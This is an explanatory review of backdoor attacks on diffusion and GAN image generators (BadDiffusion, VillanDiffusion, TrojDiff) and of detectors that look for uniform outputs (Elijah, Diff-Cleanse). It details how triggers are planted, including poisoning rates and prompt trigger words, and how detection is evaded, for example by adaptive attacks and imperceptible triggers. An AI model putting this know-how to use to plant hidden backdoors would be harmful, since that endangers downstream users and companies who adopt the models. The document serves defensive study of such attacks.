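# Output consistency as a signal of backdoors in generative models

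## How a backdoored generator works, and why uniform outputs might reveal it

A generative model is a program that learns from a collection of images, texts or sounds and then produces new ones of the same kind. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone adds to the model during training. It makes the model produce an output the attacker chose, called the target, only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The target might be an offensive or illegal picture. On inputs without the trigger, the model works as its users expect.

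The risk arises because many users download a large image generator from a public site such as Hugging Face and adapt it, rather than pay to train their own. *Elijah* (An, Chou and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a start-up that builds a paid image service on a downloaded model. Whoever planted the backdoor can use the service to generate an illegal image and expose the company to prosecution. Before adopting the model, the company would probably have generated thousands of pictures and compared their quality with real ones, but a model with a well-made backdoor passes that check.

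Many backdoors make a model produce the same image every time the trigger appears. Several detectors therefore generate a batch of outputs, measure how similar they are, and treat unusual similarity as a sign that the model is compromised. Whether this inference is sound depends on how these models generate images and on what the attacker changes.

### From noise to image

Most of the research concerns diffusion models, the family to which the image generator Stable Diffusion belongs. Training starts by spoiling pictures with Gaussian noise, written N(0, I): every pixel value is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. If x₀ is a training picture and ε is such noise, the spoiled picture at step t is

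x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The number ᾱ_t falls from about 1 to about 0 as t rises to the last step T, so x_T is practically pure noise. A neural network learns to estimate the noise ε from x_t and t by minimising the squared error.

To make a new picture, the user draws fresh noise from N(0, I) and runs the process backwards. Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, set out the two standard procedures, or samplers. The older one, DDPM (denoising diffusion probabilistic model), removes part of the estimated noise at each step and then adds a little new noise z:

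x_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) · [x_t − (1 − α_t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)] + √β̃_t · z

Here ε_θ is the network's estimate, α_t is the single-step factor whose running product gives ᾱ_t, and β̃_t is a small variance that the noise schedule fixes. DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit model) adds no new noise. It computes from x_t an estimate x̂₀ of the finished picture and mixes that with the estimated noise at the next lower level:

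x_{t−1} = √ᾱ_{t−1} · x̂₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_{t−1}) · ε_θ(x_t, t)

The DDIM sampler can skip steps, so 50 steps may be enough instead of 1,000. It is also deterministic, which means the image depends only on the starting noise. Running it twice from the same noise gives the same image on any model, clean or backdoored, so similarity between outputs is informative only when they start from different noise.

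In a text-to-image model, a second network, the text encoder, turns the prompt into a list of numbers called an embedding. The denoising network uses the embedding at every step, through a mechanism called cross-attention, which lets the prompt steer the estimate. The process still starts from random noise, so an attacker can put a trigger in the noise or the prompt.

### Planting the backdoor

Chou, Chen and Ho (2022), in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, put it in the noise. Their attack, BadDiffusion, trains the network on two spoiling processes at once. Most training pictures go through the ordinary one. For the remaining share, the poisoning rate, the attacker replaces the picture with the target y and lets a pattern r that contains the trigger grow as the target fades:

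x′_t = √ᾱ_t · y + (1 − √ᾱ_t) · r + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

At the first step this is the target alone. At the last it is r plus noise, which is a draw from N(r, I), the ordinary noise distribution with its centre moved from 0 to r. On the poisoned samples the network learns to return the noise plus a scaled copy of r, so each backward step takes out some of the trigger together with the noise and moves the image towards y. The attacker leaves the sampler alone and only changes where it starts. Noise from N(0, I) ends at an ordinary picture; noise from N(r, I) ends at the target. (During training r is a dataset picture with the trigger pasted on. In use the attacker adds just the trigger to the noise.)

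The attack can work with little poisoned data and little retraining. Chou and colleagues found that poisoning 5% of the training data was enough for most of their trigger and target pairs on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. They started from a clean public model and retrained it for 50 passes through the data, though in some cases ten were enough. They also tested the attack on a set of celebrity faces, with a pair of eyeglasses as the trigger and a picture of a cat as the target. With half the training samples poisoned, the model's ordinary faces scored about 10% better than the clean model's on the usual measure of distance between generated and real images, so a buyer who relied on that measure would have preferred the backdoored model.

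BadDiffusion works poorly with deterministic samplers, a weakness that the same three researchers explained and fixed about six months later in *VillanDiffusion* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023). They derive the correction along r that the network must learn and find that it is twice as large for a deterministic sampler as for a random one. BadDiffusion trains the network to make only the smaller correction. VillanDiffusion lets the attacker choose the size to suit the sampler, and it extends to other types of diffusion model. Their one-sentence summary of a check with DDIM says that BadDiffusion succeeds in the deterministic setting and fails in the random one, but this is probably a slip, since it contradicts both their derivation and their tests on other deterministic samplers. A tester may therefore find that a working backdoor shows up poorly, or not at all, under a sampler the attacker did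 not plan for.

The VillanDiffusion paper also puts triggers in the prompt. Chou and colleagues retrained Stable Diffusion, but not its text encoder, so that adding a trigger word to the caption produced a fixed target image. The nonsense word "mignneko" worked well. The word "anonymous" worked on captions of celebrity faces but badly on captions of Pokémon, where adding it hardly changed the embedding. When captions with and without the trigger have nearly the same embedding, the model tends to produce the target about equally often for both, which exposes the backdoor in ordinary use.

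Both attacks have a fixed target, one particular image. Chen, Song and Li (2023), in *TrojDiff*, allow more. Their triggered noise comes from N(μ, γ²I), where μ is a faint copy of the trigger and γ, a number below 1, shrinks the random part. One trigger was a Hello Kitty picture that they blended into the whole noise image with γ = 0.6, and the other a white square in the corner. An and colleagues point out that the attacker must also switch to a separate backward procedure to set TrojDiff off, which BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion do not require. TrojDiff's targets are of three types:

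| Target | Example on CIFAR-10 | Result with the DDPM sampler, average of both triggers |
|---|---|---|
| One image | a picture of Mickey Mouse | mean squared error from the target 0.0000125 |
| A class inside the training data | horses | a classifier recognised 84.7% of outputs as horses |
| A class outside the training data | the handwritten digit 8 | a classifier recognised 99.55% of outputs as an 8 |

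The same classifier recognised only 90% of real horse photographs, so 84.7% is a stronger result than it appears. None of the three reduced ordinary image quality much.

With the two class targets, the model draws a different horse, or a different 8, on each run. Later attacks on text-to-image models allow even more variation. *BackdoorDM* (2025), a benchmark of such attacks, has separate categories for backdoors that replace an object in the scene and those that add a style.

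### The inference from uniformity

An inference from uniform outputs to a backdoor needs three premises:

1. Triggered outputs are alike.
2. Clean outputs vary.
3. The tester can get the trigger into the input.

For a fixed target, the first premise clearly holds. If triggered images have a mean squared error of at most m from the target on average, two of them differ from each other by at most 4m on average, which is 0.00005 in TrojDiff's Mickey Mouse case. No generator of varied photographs produces images that similar without a backdoor. For a varied target, the premise holds only for the content of the images. Two horses can differ in colour, pose and background, so a pixel-by-pixel comparison may find them about as different as any two photographs in the collection. Comparing what the pictures show would work better, but a tester would still have to decide how many horses in a row suggest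 a backdoor.

The second premise, that a clean generator produces varied outputs, holds for ordinary noise but is less reliable when a tester feeds the model unusual inputs. *Diff-Cleanse* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) reports that clean models also have input patterns that make their outputs alike, although nobody planted them. A detector that finds one of these natural triggers may wrongly flag a clean model as backdoored.

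The third premise looks like a technicality and turns out to shape the whole field.

### Why ordinary sampling finds nothing

The simplest test would be to generate a great many images from ordinary noise and look for repeats. An idealised calculation shows why it fails. Suppose the backdoor comes on whenever the starting noise lies closer to r, the centre of the triggered distribution, than to 0, the centre of the ordinary one. The boundary is then the plane halfway between the two centres. A noise image crosses it when its component in the direction of r exceeds ‖r‖/2, where ‖r‖ is the length of r, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. The component of Gaussian noise in any one direction is itself a standard normal number. The chance that ordinary noise crosses is therefore

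Φ(−‖r‖/2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The size of the image drops out, and only the strength of the trigger counts.

A trigger with ‖r‖ = 10 is modest, slightly smaller than a shift of 1 in each of the three colour channels across a patch of six by six pixels. For this trigger, the probability that a generated image is the target is Φ(−5), about 3 in 10 million. A tester who generates 10,000 images has roughly a 0.3% chance of seeing the target at all, and a test of uniformity needs at least two target images to find a matching pair. The tester would have to generate about seven million images to expect two, and one identical pair among millions would leave the average similarity almost unchanged.

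A real network may not switch at the halfway plane, because training fixes its behaviour near the two centres but not in the region between them. The true figure could therefore be larger or smaller. Ordinary noise would activate a weak trigger more often (the same formula gives 16% for ‖r‖ = 2), but attackers have reason to avoid weak triggers because they are also less reliable. When Chen and colleagues made the blended trigger fainter by raising γ from 0.6 to 0.9, the share of DDPM outputs that hit the target class fell from 90.1% to 83.4%. They attribute this to overlap between triggered and ordinary noise, which makes the two harder for the model to distinguish. Reducing that overlap makes a backdoor more reliable and also less likely to show up in ordinary outputs.

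TrojDiff does not fit the formula exactly, because its triggered noise has a smaller spread as well as a different centre. The smaller spread makes ordinary noise even less likely to trigger the backdoor by accident. For CIFAR-10, where a noise image has 3,072 values, triggered noise with γ = 0.6 lies about 33 from its centre μ, while ordinary noise lies 55 or more from μ. Both distances vary by less than 1 from draw to draw.

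Prompt triggers raise a similar difficulty. The trigger "mignneko" is one of about 209 billion possible strings of eight lowercase letters, and a tester who tries ordinary captions will not come across it.

Before anyone had attacked diffusion models, Rawat, Levacher and Sinn met this obstacle in *The Devil is in the GAN* (2021), which studied backdoors in generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN trains a generator against a second network that tries to tell the generator's outputs from real data. The finished generator turns a short list of random numbers into an image in a single pass. Their trigger was one particular list of 100 numbers, and their target was an icon of a devil's face. They first prove that a tester who samples at random has a nonzero probability of seeing an abnormal output if the trigger is a possible random draw, the target is clearly separate from normal outputs,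 and the generator is a continuous function. This is because inputs around the trigger must produce images between normal outputs and the target.

Random sampling may almost never reveal a backdoor, even if the chance is above zero. Rawat and colleagues imagine a backdoor with so many triggers that any input whose numbers are all positive produces an abnormal picture. With d numbers, the chance of drawing such an input is 2^(−d), which is about 3 in 10^39 for d = 128, a common size. Their experiments support this. They drew a million images from each backdoored generator and recorded the squared distance between the devil's face and the image nearest to it. For handwritten digits, this distance was 1,820 for a clean generator and almost the same, 1,814, for two attacks that retrain a finished generator. An attack that trains the generator from scratch lowered it to 882 on the digits, and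 an older attack called BAAAN lowered it from 1,078 to 337 on CIFAR-10. Detection would be harder for a real tester, who would not know the target and so could not measure the distance to it.

A backdoor is even harder to detect if the attacker builds the generator with a switch that sends only the trigger to a second generator. Inputs near the trigger are then unaffected, and sampling without the trigger cannot find the target. Rawat and colleagues conclude that the defender must be able to inspect the model's internals, where the unusual branch in the computation is easy to see.

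### Getting the trigger into the input

A tester who cannot expect to find the trigger by chance can try to recover it from the model. In trigger inversion, the tester starts with an arbitrary pattern and adjusts it by optimisation until the model responds as a backdoored model would. Rawat and colleagues tried a simple version, searching for the input whose output came closest to the devil's face. The search recovered the target almost perfectly for most of their attacks. It failed for one attack on the digit generator, where the smallest distance from the target it reached was 816, compared with 821 for the clean generator.

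That search again assumed a known target. Uniformity is useful when the target is unknown, because a tester can still check whether a candidate trigger makes the outputs resemble one another. An and colleagues make this argument for Elijah, which reconstructs a trigger and then measures how similar the resulting images are. This reconstruction, called trigger inversion, is used for model-level detection, which means deciding whether a given model contains a backdoor.

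The alternative is to let the attacker supply the trigger, so that the tester doesn't have to search for it. In input-level detection, whoever runs an image service checks each input that users submit for a trigger. UFID, for instance, perturbs the input and checks how much the outputs change. However, this method can't reveal that a model has a backdoor until somebody tries to use it.

The two approaches usually assume different degrees of access. With white-box access, the tester can read the model's weights and internal signals. Gradient-based trigger inversion needs this access because the tester must compute how a small change in the input would alter the result. With black-box access, the tester can only submit inputs and look at outputs, as a customer of a commercial service does.

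Any such detector produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which a score counts as suspicious. The false-positive rate is the share of clean models, or clean inputs, that the detector flags at that threshold. When An and colleagues have only clean models to calibrate on, they pick the false-positive rate first, such as 5%, and set the threshold to match. A looser threshold catches more backdoors but also flags more clean models. At a 5% rate, a model-level detector flags one clean model in twenty, while an input-level detector on a service that handles a million clean requests a day flags 50,000 of them.

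Researchers also report the AUC (area under the curve), which does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored case scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A detector that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and one that ranks every backdoored case above every clean case has an AUC of 1. The AUC describes the ranking as a whole, so a detector with an AUC of 0.95 may still flag many clean cases at the threshold its user needs.

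## Elijah: pairwise distance and total variation after reconstructing the trigger

An and colleagues released Elijah in November 2023 and describe it as the first method for detecting and removing backdoors in diffusion models. Three of its eleven authors (Chou, Chen and Ho) had earlier designed two of the attacks, BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion. Elijah detects backdoors at the model level and needs white-box access but no training images. The tester searches the model for a candidate trigger, adds it to 16 draws of noise, generates 16 images, and measures how similar and how noisy the images are.

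### Searching for the trigger

Because the tester doesn't know the target, An and colleagues look for a trace of the trigger in the network's noise estimate. On ordinary noise the estimates average out to zero, because the noise itself does. On triggered noise they average out to the scaled-down copy of the trigger r that a backdoored network has learned to return. The tester therefore wants a pattern τ that comes back, at reduced strength, in the network's average output:

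minimise over τ: ‖E[M(ε + τ, T)] − λτ‖

M is the network, T is the step at which generation begins, ε is a draw from N(0, I), and E is the average over many draws. An and colleagues set λ, the reduced strength, to 0.5.

The search begins with a τ whose pixel values are random numbers between 0 and 1. In each round the tester adds τ to a new batch of noise images, runs the network once, averages the outputs and compares the average with 0.5τ. Gradient descent then changes τ slightly to shrink the difference. For the basic DDPM models, An and colleagues use 100 rounds, with batches of 100 for 32-by-32 pictures and only 20 for 256-by-256 ones because of limited graphics card memory. The noise left in the average has a standard deviation of about 0.1 per pixel with 100 draws and about 0.22 with 20, while a trigger pixel of strength 1 contributes 0.5. Using new noise in every round evens out some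 of this error.

The search uses only the first step of generation, step T, though there may be a thousand. At that step, triggered inputs follow N(τ, I), so the tester can sample them directly for any guess at τ. At any later step, the input depends on the network's earlier outputs, so the tester would have to run the model down to that step for each new guess. Using only the first step loses little if the attack also affects that step, as the 2023 attacks did. With only one step to evaluate, each round of the search needs one pass through the network. For small images, 100 rounds of 100 images take 10,000 image passes, each with a gradient, which is comparable to the 16,000 passes needed to generate 16 images in a thousand steps.

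The value 0.5 came from trial. An and colleagues tried λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 on some of their models and kept the value that detected best. Tuning of this kind can flatter a method's results, but here there is also a theoretical reason for the number. Truong and Le (2025), in *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, work out how much of the trigger a network backdoored with BadDiffusion must return at each step:

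λ_t ≈ (1 − √α_t) · √(1 − ᾱ_t) / (1 − α_t)

Since 1 − α_t equals (1 − √α_t)(1 + √α_t), this simplifies to √(1 − ᾱ_t) / (1 + √α_t). At step T the numerator is nearly 1, and in the standard thousand-step schedule α_T is 0.98, which gives λ_T ≈ 0.503. λ_t falls to about 0.48 halfway through and to 0.16 with a hundred steps left, so the trace is also strongest at the first step. The appendix to the Elijah paper lists the same expression, up to sign, among the parameters of BadDiffusion, though An and colleagues do not use it to justify their choice.

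A clean network should instead return its input at step T, because that input is almost pure noise and is therefore the best estimate of the noise. If it still does so when someone shifts the noise by τ, its average output is τ, twice the value in the formula. The mismatch is then 0.5‖τ‖, which disappears only if τ shrinks to zero.

A pattern of zeros satisfies the formula for every model, clean or backdoored, because the model's average estimate for ordinary noise is zero, and so is λτ. A small loss is therefore not evidence of a backdoor, and the search on a backdoored model has to find a real trigger before it drifts to the zero pattern. Starting from a pattern far from zero presumably helps. The formula only supplies a candidate trigger, so Elijah's verdict depends on the generated images.

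The reconstructed trigger need not be the attacker's own. An and colleagues show several reconstructed triggers beside the real ones, and they usually differ but still produce the target. This fits the idealised picture of a boundary between ordinary and triggered noise, in which any shift that moves the noise far enough across the boundary produces the target. The scale may not need to be exact either. VillanDiffusion's correction is twice as large for deterministic samplers as for random ones, so by the reasoning above, the matching λ for models attacked with the larger correction would be near 1. The appendix gives no value other than 0.5, yet Elijah detected all of these models.

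### Scoring the images

With a candidate τ in hand, the tester draws 16 noise images from N(τ, I), generates 16 pictures x₁ to x₁₆ and computes the uniformity score:

S = E‖x_i − x_j‖, averaged over all pairs with i ≠ j

Sixteen pictures make 120 pairs. The name is a little misleading because S is a distance, so a low score means the pictures are alike. A backdoored model that produces its fixed target every time scores near zero.

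The other measurement is total variation, or TV, which An and colleagues gloss on their conference poster as the "noisiness of the outputs". Their paper calls it "Total Variance loss" and prints no formula. The usual definition adds up the absolute differences between each pixel and its neighbours to the right and below, so that noise scores high and a smooth picture low:

TV(x) = Σ |x(i, j+1) − x(i, j)| + Σ |x(i+1, j) − x(i, j)|

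An and colleagues give two reasons for including total variation (TV). An attacker's target is an image, not noise, so a working trigger should lead to smooth outputs. A clean model has never trained on shifted noise, so adding the reconstructed trigger τ usually makes it produce poor images. Elijah therefore treats low TV as suspicious.

Batches of three 2-by-2 greyscale images illustrate the scores. A semicolon separates the upper and lower rows of pixels, with 0 for black and 1 for white. Suppose the tester flags S below 0.5 and TV below 3.

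| Batch | Images | S | Mean TV | Which threshold flags it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copies of a simple picture | [1, 1; 0, 0], [1, 1; 0, 0.1], [1, 0.9; 0, 0] | 0.11 | 2.0 | both |
| Noise | [1, 0; 0, 1], [0, 1; 1, 0], [1, 0; 1, 0] | 1.61 | 3.3 | neither |
| All black | [0, 0; 0, 0] three times | 0 | 0 | both |
| Near-copies of a busy picture | [1, 0; 0, 1], [1, 0; 0, 0.9], [0.9, 0; 0, 1] | 0.11 | 3.9 | uniformity only |
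| Different smooth pictures | [1, 1; 0, 0], [0, 0; 1, 1], [1, 1; 1, 1] | 1.61 | 1.3 | TV only |

In the near-copies of the simple picture, two of the three pairs differ by 0.1 in one pixel. The third differs by 0.1 in two pixels, a distance of √0.02, or about 0.14. The mean distance across the three pairs is 0.11. Each picture has a TV of 2, nearly all from the edge between the white row and the black one.

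The first two rows are the cases that An and colleagues had in mind, a backdoored model that repeats its target and a clean model that produces poor pictures from strange input. The all-black batch shows where their second reason can fail. If a clean model responds to strange input with blank images, those pictures are also poor, but they are alike and perfectly smooth, so both thresholds flag the model. The natural triggers that Jiang and colleagues found show that clean models can produce uniform outputs. The last two rows concern TV alone. The TV threshold can miss a backdoor whose target is a detailed photograph, and it can flag a clean model that produces varied but plain pictures.

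In the example in An and colleagues' overview diagram, the backdoored model has a uniformity score of 0.0001 and a TV of 2,849, while the clean model has 0.4757 and 4,398. The clean model's uniformity score is several thousand times the backdoored model's, and its TV is about one and a half times as high.

These numbers also suggest that the software does not apply the printed formula literally. If two 32-by-32 colour images had a plain distance of 0.4757, their pixel values would typically differ by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and nobody could tell the images apart. Yet 0.4757 is supposed to be the score of varied pictures, so the program probably averages over pixels. Anyone who wants to reuse a threshold needs to know which convention was used, especially for TV. A 256-by-256 picture has about 66 times as many neighbouring pairs as a 32-by-32 one, so a raw sum that is low for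 a 256-by-256 face may be very high for a small photograph. A tester needs clean reference models that generate pictures of the same size, or has to divide by the number of pairs.

### From scores to a verdict

How the tester uses the two scores depends on which other models are available for comparison. If the tester has examples of both clean and backdoored models, An and colleagues train a random forest on those models' scores. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each of which checks the scores against a series of thresholds, such as whether S is below a certain value, and then votes on whether the model is backdoored. The forest can learn combinations, for instance that low S is more suspicious when TV is also low, and it works well even though the two scores are on very different scales.

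If only clean models are available, An and colleagues use one score at a time and set its threshold to give a chosen false-positive rate. They use 80% of their 151 clean models, about 121, to set the threshold. If all of these go into one list and the rate is 5%, the threshold is the seventh-lowest score, with six clean models below it. A single unusual clean model near the bottom of the list can therefore move the threshold and change how many backdoors the detector catches. The 5% rate also applies to other models only to the extent that they resemble those in the list.

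### The evaluation

An and colleagues tested Elijah on 151 clean and 296 backdoored models, using 13 samplers and the three attacks on noise inputs known at the time (BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion). Most of the models generate CIFAR-10 pictures or celebrity faces. The collection includes DDPMs, noise conditional score networks (NCSNs) and latent diffusion models (LDMs). NCSNs are related to DDPMs but add noise on a different schedule, and LDMs run the whole process on a compressed version of the image.

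An and colleagues always leave the tested attack out of the training data. To test detection of BadDiffusion, for instance, they train the forest on models backdoored with the other two attacks, plus 80% of the clean models. They then test it on all the BadDiffusion models and the remaining clean ones. This is a better test than mixing the attacks at random, because a defender will usually face an attack that nobody has catalogued.

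| Attack | Models | Random forest | Uniformity threshold | TV threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | DDPM, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 92.04% | 98.23% |
| BadDiffusion | DDPM, faces | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TrojDiff | DDPM and DDIM, CIFAR-10 | 98.36% | 100% | 96.36% |
| VillanDiffusion | NCSN, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| VillanDiffusion | LDM, faces | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| VillanDiffusion | deterministic samplers, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | 98.50% |

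The figures are detection accuracies, and both threshold columns use a false-positive rate of 5% on the clean training models. The results are very good for fixed targets and the triggers of the time. They support the basic idea that a trigger reconstructed from one step of the network produces images that reveal the backdoor.

Uniformity has the lowest figure in the table, even though it separated the printed example sharply. The percentages in that row are consistent with a test set of 113 models. If so, the uniformity threshold made nine errors and the TV threshold made two. Accuracy doesn't distinguish a missed backdoor from a false alarm, so the cause of the errors is uncertain. The search may have failed on some backdoored models, which then still produced varied pictures. Or a few clean models may have scored so low that the threshold was set below the scores of some backdoored models.

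TV does surprisingly well on its own for a method based on similarity between pictures, since it is computed for each picture separately. The targets may partly explain this. The ones An and colleagues mention include a pink hat, a box and Mickey Mouse, all plain drawings with large flat areas, which give them lower TV than most photographs. The TV threshold may in effect be detecting simple targets. An attacker who wants to embarrass a company would more likely choose a photograph, and detection would then have to rely mostly on the uniformity score.

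The accuracies are weaker evidence about clean models than about backdoored ones. Each test set contains at most about 30 clean models (20% of 151). A detector that wrongly flagged 9% of clean models on average would still classify 30 of them correctly about 6% of the time. An accuracy of 100% is therefore compatible with a false-positive rate that would be a problem for anyone screening a public site with thousands of models.

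Leaving one attack out also doesn't test the forest on a new kind of attack. All three attacks shift the mean of the starting noise and train the network to carry that shift along, which is the behaviour the search is designed to find. The results don't cover varied targets either. An and colleagues count an attack as successful when the output is close enough to one particular image, and they report nothing on TrojDiff's class targets. The method doesn't cover prompt triggers, because τ is a pattern in the noise.

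TrojDiff relies on its own backward procedure and on noise with a smaller spread than the N(τ, I) from which Elijah samples. An and colleagues do not say whether they used that procedure or the ordinary one to generate the 16 images. A defender who knows nothing of the attack has only the ordinary one, so if An and colleagues used TrojDiff's, the results in the TrojDiff row are more favourable than such a defender could expect.

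Two smaller experiments vary the attack's settings. In one, An and colleagues used TrojDiff with a white square as the trigger and Mickey Mouse as the target, and Elijah detected the backdoor at all seven sizes of the square, from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9 pixels. In the other, they used BadDiffusion, and Elijah detected the backdoor at all seven poisoning rates, from 5% to 90%. Both experiments test easy cases. A white square is about the simplest pattern to search for, and Chou and colleagues had found the lowest rate, 5%, sufficient for most of their backdoors, so it was not chosen to make the backdoor hard to detect.

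All these results date from 2023 and early 2024, when An and colleagues published the conference version. In later tests, Truong and Le found that Elijah performed poorly with more complex triggers and low poisoning rates.

### Removing the backdoor

An and colleagues also use the reconstructed trigger to repair the model. They freeze a copy of the network and retrain the original so that its estimate for noise with the trigger matches the frozen copy's estimate for the same noise without the trigger. A second loss term keeps the estimates for ordinary noise from changing. After only 20 updates, the attacker's real trigger no longer produces the target.

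However, a new search on the repaired model finds another trigger that works. The 20 updates had disabled one trigger but left the target stored in the network. An and colleagues therefore add ordinary training on clean pictures, either 10% of the real training data or pictures generated by the backdoored model. In the case they plot, attack success falls to zero within five passes through the data. Across all their models, the backdoor disappears completely or almost completely, and the usual measure of distance from real images worsens by 3% on average. Training on the same 10% of clean data without the trigger-specific terms leaves attack success close to 100%, so a company that adapts a backdoored model to its own pictures should not expect this to remove the backdoor.

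### Attackers who know the method

A defence may fail once attackers know how it works. An and colleagues tried two adaptive attacks, designed with full knowledge of Elijah, and both failed.

In one attack, the attacker adds Elijah's repair objective to the backdoor training, aiming for a network that produces the target without a shift at step T. The backdoor failed, and An and colleagues say this is expected because the attack needs the shift that the added objective suppresses. In the other, the attacker trains step T only on clean data and begins the shift at step T − 1, one step after the step Elijah searches. This backdoor also failed. They say this is because a clean step T does not produce the shifted input that step T − 1 was trained to receive.

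Both explanations look incomplete once the effect of a single step is calculated. In the thousand-step DDPM sampler, the first backward step subtracts the noise estimate with a weight of about 0.02. To follow the backdoor's intended path, the centre of the triggered noise should still be at r after this step. If the network at step T behaves like a clean one and returns r, the centre moves to 0.99r, and if it returns none of r, as the repair objective trains it to do, the centre moves to about 1.01r. A 1% error in the first step hardly seems enough to keep the other 999 steps from reaching the target.

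A likelier cause is that the same network is used at every step. It receives the step number as an input, and the inputs for T and T − 1 are nearly identical, so training it to ignore the trigger at one step probably weakens its response at the others. The repair experiment supports this, since its first 20 updates also train on step T alone and disable the real trigger for the whole process.

If that is right, the two failures show that an attacker cannot easily hide the shift at step T by retraining an ordinary network, but a backdoor might still work without a detectable shift there. An attacker who builds the model could use a separate network for the first step, much as Rawat and colleagues' GAN attack uses a switch to send the trigger to a second generator, although a defender who inspected the model's structure might notice. An and colleagues give no measurements for the two attempts,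 so it is hard to judge how close either came to succeeding.

Neither attempt targets the two scores. An attacker could keep the same shift and choose a target that varies, which raises S, or a detailed photograph, which raises TV. The attacker could also design a trigger that gradient descent has trouble finding, because Elijah's scores are not useful if the search finds the wrong pattern. *TooBad* (2026) makes progress in this direction with an attack whose trigger is designed to be imperceptible, and tests it against Elijah and two later defences that also reconstruct triggers. All three detected VillanDiffusion, but none detected any of the models backdoored with the new attack.

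## Diff-Cleanse: searching for a trigger that makes outputs alike

Elijah looks for a trace of the trigger in the network's first noise estimate, then checks whether the pictures are alike. If an attack leaves a different trace, Elijah compares pictures made with the wrong trigger. Diff-Cleanse, which Jiang and colleagues released in 2024, instead searches directly for a pattern that makes the finished pictures alike. Its premise is that attackers want a trigger to work every time, however they plant it.

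Like Elijah, Diff-Cleanse works at the model level and needs white-box access but no training images. It uses fixed thresholds, so the tester does not need the collection of clean models that Elijah uses for comparison.

### Similarity as the objective

The search starts from a random pattern g. In each round the tester adds g to a batch of noise images and runs the sampler to the end. The image encoder of CLIP, a public model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, then turns each finished picture x into an embedding e(x). The similarity loss is

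ℓ_s = 1 − average of cos(e(x_i), e(x_j)) over pairs of pictures

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so the loss reaches zero when all the pictures have the same embedding. An optimiser adjusts g to lower the loss before the next round.

CLIP embeddings depend more on what a picture shows than on its exact pixels, so pictures of two horses in different poses have fairly similar embeddings. Diff-Cleanse can therefore also look for TrojDiff's class targets.

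The search takes a lot of computation because it needs finished pictures. Each round takes 1,000 passes through the network per image with the DDPM sampler and 50 with DDIM, while Elijah needs one. Calculating exactly how a change in g alters the finished pictures would also require following the gradient back through every one of those steps. In the first version of the paper, Jiang and colleagues avoid this by assuming a formula for the poisoned spoiling process in which x_T contains √ᾱ_T · x₀, and taking the derivative of x₀ with respect to x_T from that formula. Taken literally, this gives the same constant, 1/√ᾱ_T, for every pixel, as if each pixel of the picture depended only on the same pixel of the noise. A real network mixes information across the whole picture, so the resulting direction is only a rough guide.

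It seems good enough. On one graphics card, the search took about eight minutes for CIFAR-10 models backdoored with BadDiffusion, five for VillanDiffusion and two for TrojDiff. Training these models took between 18 and 51 hours.

The assumed formula also helps with TrojDiff, whose backdoor needs its own backward procedure. Jiang and colleagues use the formula to derive a general backward procedure, which a tester can run with any candidate trigger without knowing the attacker's equations.

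### Clean models have triggers too

A search for similar outputs can also succeed on a clean model because of natural triggers, which are patterns that nobody planted. Jiang and colleagues find them in both clean and backdoored models and attribute them to ordinary training. The images these triggers produce are usually meaningless to people. Some look like random noise, and others are a single colour, such as black.

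This could happen because nothing in the similarity loss limits the size of g. If g adds 10 to every pixel, the random part of the noise, with a standard deviation of 1, is small by comparison, and every input in the batch is nearly the same extreme picture. The network has never trained on anything like it. If its outputs exceed the maximum pixel value, the software clips them to that maximum, and the whole batch comes out white. Pictures of noise may count as alike because CLIP probably represents them all in much the same way, as static, even though they differ at almost every pixel.

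Similarity is weaker evidence of a backdoor in Diff-Cleanse than in Elijah, because Diff-Cleanse searches for a trigger that makes outputs similar. Such a search can produce similar images even when it fails. Truong and Le report that when trigger inversion fails in their experiments, the generated images are highly random, so a failed search doesn't look like a backdoor.

With the similarity loss alone, detection accuracy was only 65% for BadDiffusion, 51% for VillanDiffusion and 75% for TrojDiff. In the failed cases, the search had settled on patterns that produced flat colours or noise. A backdoored model that responds this way is still correctly flagged, even though the search hasn't found its trigger, so most of the errors were probably false alarms on clean models.

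### The entropy band

The remedy is a second loss term, based on the entropy H of each picture, a measure of how varied its pixel values are. The term penalises any picture outside a band from 0.1 to 8.5:

ℓ_e = Σ_i [max(H(x_i) − 8.5, 0) + max(0.1 − H(x_i), 0)]

The search then minimises ℓ_s + λℓ_e, where λ sets the weight of the entropy term and is unrelated to Elijah's λ. In the first version of the paper, Jiang and colleagues adjust λ during the search to keep the two terms at a similar size. Adding the entropy term raised accuracy to 100% for BadDiffusion and TrojDiff and to 97% for VillanDiffusion.

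They do not state a formula or a unit for H. The usual choice for pictures is Shannon entropy in bits:

H = −Σ_k p_k · log₂ p_k

Here p_k is the share of pixels with brightness k. The values below are for 32-by-32-pixel greyscale pictures, with total variation (TV) calculated on brightness scaled from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

| Picture | Entropy in bits | TV |
|---|---|---|
| All black | 0 | 0 |
| White square of 3 by 3 pixels on black | 0.07 | 12 |
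| Left half black, right half white | 1 | 32 |
| Chessboard with squares of one pixel | 1 | 1,984 |
| Random greys, 256 levels | about 7.8 | about 660 |

Elijah sets no lower limit on TV, so an all-black batch gets the most suspicious TV score possible. Under the entropy band, the same batch indicates that the search has gone wrong. The band is clearly the better rule for blank pictures from clean models.

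Entropy is worse than TV for detecting noise because it depends only on how many pixels have each brightness, not on where they are. Rearranging the half-and-half picture into the chessboard, or shuffling the pixels of a photograph, would raise TV sharply but leave entropy unchanged.

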